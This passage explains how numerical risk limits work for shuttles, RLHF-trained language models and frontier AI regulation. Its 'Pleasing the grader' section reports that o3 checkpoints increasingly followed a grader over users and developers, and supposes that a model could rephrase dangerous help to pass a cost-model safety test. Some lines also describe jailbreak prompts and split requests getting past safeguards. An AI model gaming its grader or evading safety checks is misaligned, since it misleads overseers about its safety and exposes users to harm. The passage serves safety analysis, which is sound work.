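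Sometimes the limit is sensible but nobody can yet show that a new system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that an authority could set a less strict requirement at first, provided it openly treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Ciuffo and colleagues instead suggest a stricter figure than $10^{-7}$ to make up for missing data.

A small fleet makes the more lenient approach easier to defend. If the regulator allowed $10^{-6}$ deaths per hour, ten times the EU figure, 100 shuttles would cause about 0.37 deaths a year, the same as 1,000 shuttles at the EU figure. Each passenger would still face ten times the risk per hour, so the regulator would need to tell them. It should also decide in advance the date or number of service hours at which the stricter limit takes effect, because an operator running 1,000 shuttles will have strong reasons to ask for more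 time.

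## Risk limits for language models and AI agents

Developers can train a language model under a cost limit much as they would train a shuttle. The model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state, and the answer is the action. Training works fairly well, but choosing the limit is much harder because no regulator has published an acceptable rate of harmful answers, and the cost in these methods is a score with no fixed relation to deaths, injuries or money.

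### Learning a cost from human judgements

Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. For example, if somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a more complete answer is also more dangerous.

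Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the first ranking and a cost model from the second. The training problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $R$ and $C$ are the two learned scores. An adjustable multiplier enforces the limit, as it did for the shuttle.

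Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest version to find new weaknesses. The share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the model also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable penalty.

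### What a cost of zero means

The cost model assumes that the probability of an annotator judging answer A more harmful than answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(A)-C(B))}}$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between the costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave them unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where zero lies.

Dai and colleagues used a second kind of judgement to set the zero point of the cost scale. Annotators labelled each answer safe or harmful, and training pushed the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The position of zero therefore depends on the labelling rules. The annotation guide listed 14 categories of harm, ranging from child abuse and terrorism to "controversial topics", and an answer that posed a risk in any category counted as harmful. If the guide had left out political controversy, zero would have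 moved, and the same $d$ would have permitted different answers. The annotators also agreed with each other on only 66.5 per cent of safety judgements.

The unit of cost is equally hard to interpret. If one answer's cost is 3 higher than another's, the formula predicts that annotators will call it more harmful about 95 per cent of the time. The difference measures how reliably people agree on which answer is more harmful, and gives little information about how much worse the consequences are. For example, the cost could rise by 3 from a polite reply to a mild insult, and by another 3 from the insult to instructions for a weapon.

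Safe answers can also offset harmful ones. The shuttle's costs were never below zero, so a quiet trip could not cancel out a collision, but here a safe answer has a negative cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $C \le 0$ for every answer, then limited the average instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee every answer. They set $d$ at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Suppose that nine answers cost −5 each and a tenth costs 15:

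$$\frac{9 \times (-5) + 15}{10} = -3$$

The model meets the stricter limit even though one in ten of its answers is clearly harmful. It could make the harmful answer worse and still meet the limit if it made the other nine even more cautious.

The values 0 and −3, like the benchmark limit of 25, appear in a list of training settings. Later papers add little about where the limit should come from. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls it "predefined", and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "user-specified".

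### Stronger guarantees for the same score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines Safe RLHF with the Seldonian test, which returns a policy only if fresh data support it. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, also adds a margin for uncertainty to the measured cost during training, which makes the finished model more likely to pass the test.

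HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with a test error probability $\varepsilon$ (the paper's $\delta$) of 10 per cent. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 10 per cent, so there were only just enough trials to test that rate. In a second experiment, with a single run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12.

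A more basic weakness of the guarantee is that nothing in the cost model's training data ties a score of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the safe and harmful labels. Their main experiment still uses a limit of zero, so the test can show with high confidence that the average score is below zero without showing that the answers are acceptable. The test also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release, and the researchers acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

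A criterion that compares two models does not depend on where the cost scale's zero is set. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort the costs of a new model's answers from lowest to highest, do the same for a reference model, and compare the two lists position by position. The total improvement must reach a set amount. Because the calculation uses only differences, adding a constant to every cost does not change the result. Designers can also give more weight to the most harmful answers, which gives a version based on CVaR.

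The cost model rated 97 per cent of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the reference model. But the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and two of the seven versions were less safe than Safe RLHF, at 92 and 88 per cent. The constraint also adds up improvements without subtracting for answers that get worse, so a model could satisfy it by improving its ordinary answers while its worst answers became more harmful. The paper's guarantee holds fully only if no part of the list gets worse.

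These limits apply to the finished model, but people may also read or use answers from earlier versions. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the training objective. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, so training pushes the policy away from the limit before the policy reaches it.

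In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, a multiplier-based method broke the limit at 43.5 per cent of training steps, while the new method never broke it. However, the new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to only 2.74, while the multiplier-based method reached 2.94. The experiment trained just eight parameters and used simulated judges. Human judges would be expensive, because the paper's bound on the number of judgements grows with the eighth power of the required accuracy, so getting ten times closer to the best policy could take 100 million times as many judgements.

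*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the language model generates an answer, without changing the model. This could suit a company whose risk limit changes often, since it would not have to retrain the model each time.

### Pleasing the grader

Most of these methods train against a learned cost, which can be a poor measure of harm. Li and colleagues found that their own method and Safe RLHF had nearly identical average costs (−3.03 and −2.97), but their method's answers beat the starting model's on harmlessness in 82.1 per cent of comparisons, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF.

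Training can also widen the gap between the score and the harm. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

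The experiment did not involve a cost limit, but a cost model is also a grader. A language model could learn to avoid phrases the cost model penalises while giving the same dangerous help in other words. Its measured cost would fall, and it would pass HC-RLHF's safety test, which uses the same cost model. Developers therefore need a separate judge for the final test, preferably one that checks what users could do with the answers.

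### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies with the most capable models mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these thresholds with two alternatives.

| Threshold | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The EU AI Act's $10^{25}$ operations during training | Easy to measure early | A poor guide to risk |
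| Capability | The model can automate attacks on well-defended networks | Testers can evaluate it | Does not say how much risk is acceptable |
| Risk | Release may raise the chance of a stated amount of damage by only a set number of percentage points | States directly what is acceptable | Estimates are unreliable |

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define a risk threshold, then work out how harm could occur and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. The company should base most decisions on whether a model has reached that level. This resembles the conversion from deaths per hour to collisions per trip, but relies much more on judgement. Because the risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform a release decision but not determine it.

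Companies have mostly skipped the first step, which is to define how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and all of them received less than 25 per cent on this criterion. Many policies used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions. A capability threshold that is not tied to a risk level can still trigger useful safeguards, but it provides no way to judge whether they are sufficient.

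Experts do not agree on how to fill the gap. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that conflicts of interest could distort them. They also agreed that thresholds need a justification, but reached no consensus on what would count as one. Some participants doubted that thresholds are suitable for AI at all, but the questionnaire did not ask about this, so the results may overstate support for them.

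### Numbers in the law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires risk acceptance criteria. For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, the company must define its own measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may also add risk estimates. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin, but the code sets no maximum probability of harm.

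Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a numerical limit on risk. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not what probability of it is acceptable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain their own approach.

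California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own safety frameworks, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely.

### From capability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to express the companies' differing thresholds in a common unit. OpenAI's 2025 policy bases its cyber threshold on what a model can do in an attack, such as automating one against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

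For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year $N$, the probability of success $P$, and the harm from each success $h$. The extra harm from AI is

$$s \sum_j \big(N'_j P'_j h'_j - N_j P_j h_j\big)$$

The primes mark the values with AI. The factor $s$ depends on how the company releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers, lower if only trusted customers have access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

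In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, so the annual damage is $100 million. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 1.5 per cent succeed, which raises the damage to $300 million. The extra harm is $200 million with public access, or $40 million if restricting access makes $s$ equal to 0.2. The same model therefore does five times as much extra harm with public access as with restricted access, and no limit on its answers alone could account for that difference.

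Small improvements in capability can also have large effects. An attack often needs several steps to succeed in turn, and the method multiplies their probabilities. If each of five steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60 per cent, the overall rate rises to 7.8 per cent, about two and a half times as high.

The inputs are too uncertain for a precise limit. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1 per cent increase could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological risk. For AI that automates AI research, they use the speed of AI progress instead of expected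 harm. The $1 billion in the state laws covers damage from a single incident, while their cyber figures are yearly totals, so the two are not directly comparable.

### One catastrophe in 10,000 years

Suppose that a regulator nevertheless set a ceiling of $10^{-4}$ catastrophes a year for a model that answers $10^{12}$ queries a year. Dividing as before gives

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{12}} = 10^{-16} \text{ catastrophes per query}$$

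By the rule of three, supporting this figure would take $3 \times 10^{16}$ queries without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years of use. Even if somebody could test the figure, it would mean little.

Misuse is deliberate, and attackers study language models to find out when they will fail, whereas pedestrians do not study a shuttle to find out when it will fail to brake. Even if a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 per cent of the time and its failures are random, somebody who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer. An attacker can also split the request into questions that each look innocent and add nothing to the measured risk. A billion extra harmless requests, such as requests for recipes, would lower the average risk per query without making anybody safer.

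Failures are also correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Once somebody publishes a prompt that defeats the safeguards, thousands of people can use it the same day. A shuttle fleet has this problem after a faulty update, but a language model can have it without any change to the software.

The harm from a model's answer depends on conditions outside the model. For example, someone needs skill, materials and a laboratory to make a pathogen from instructions, and the number of deaths then depends on vaccines and hospitals. The prompt and the answer contain almost none of this information, so a constraint function cannot use them to calculate the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which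 tools they connect to it.

A limit can work much better for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) if its mistakes are frequent, small and easy to count. A company might let an agent pay invoices and accept one wrong payment in 10,000. The cost is 1 for each wrong payment, the limit $d$ is $10^{-4}$ per payment, and 30,000 correct test payments would support that limit. But the test covers ordinary invoices, and a fraudster who discovers a format that fools the agent could send hundreds of invoices in that format. The company should therefore also cap the total that the agent can pay in a day, using software that the agent cannot change.

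### Marginal risk

Many assessments count only marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to existing risk. There is a good argument for this. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

Limits on the risk each model adds can still let total risk grow, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose the annual chance of some disaster is 1 per cent, and each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the existing level. The first release raises the chance to 1.1 per cent. Competitors can match that model at no marginal risk, and the next advance may raise the chance to 1.2 per cent. After ten such advances the chance has doubled to 2 per cent, although every company has kept to its limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers measure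 risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

A fixed baseline prevents the drift, just as data from a fixed year would for the US nuclear safety goals. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold has a fixed baseline because it compares the harm with a world "without generative AI". But a company can then exceed the threshold because of risks its rivals created. A regulator could resolve this by capping the total risk from all models and giving each company a share of the cap, but it would first need good enough estimates of the risk to set those shares.

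### Safety cases or probabilities

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a different basis for release decisions at OpenAI, which has introduced safety cases for its models. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. For the most capable models, a safety case usually argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

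This approach suits risks that nobody can estimate well. Reviewers can look for a flaw in each step of an argument, but they have little to examine in an unsupported claim that the annual risk is one in a million. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

However, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers could approve the same document while one believes the annual risk is 1 in 100 and the other believes it is 1 in a million. Setting a threshold in advance would expose the disagreement. It would also make it harder for a company that has already spent billions on a model to persuade itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is one of the main reasons Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds.

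Rough probabilities would improve a safety case even if nobody trusted them enough to base the decision on them alone. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability its tests missed, and the ceiling is $10^{-4}$ catastrophes a year. The safeguards and the difficulty of carrying out an attack would then have to reduce the risk by a further factor of 500. The reviewer can ask the company for evidence of that factor, and if the company has none, it should not release the model under that ceiling.
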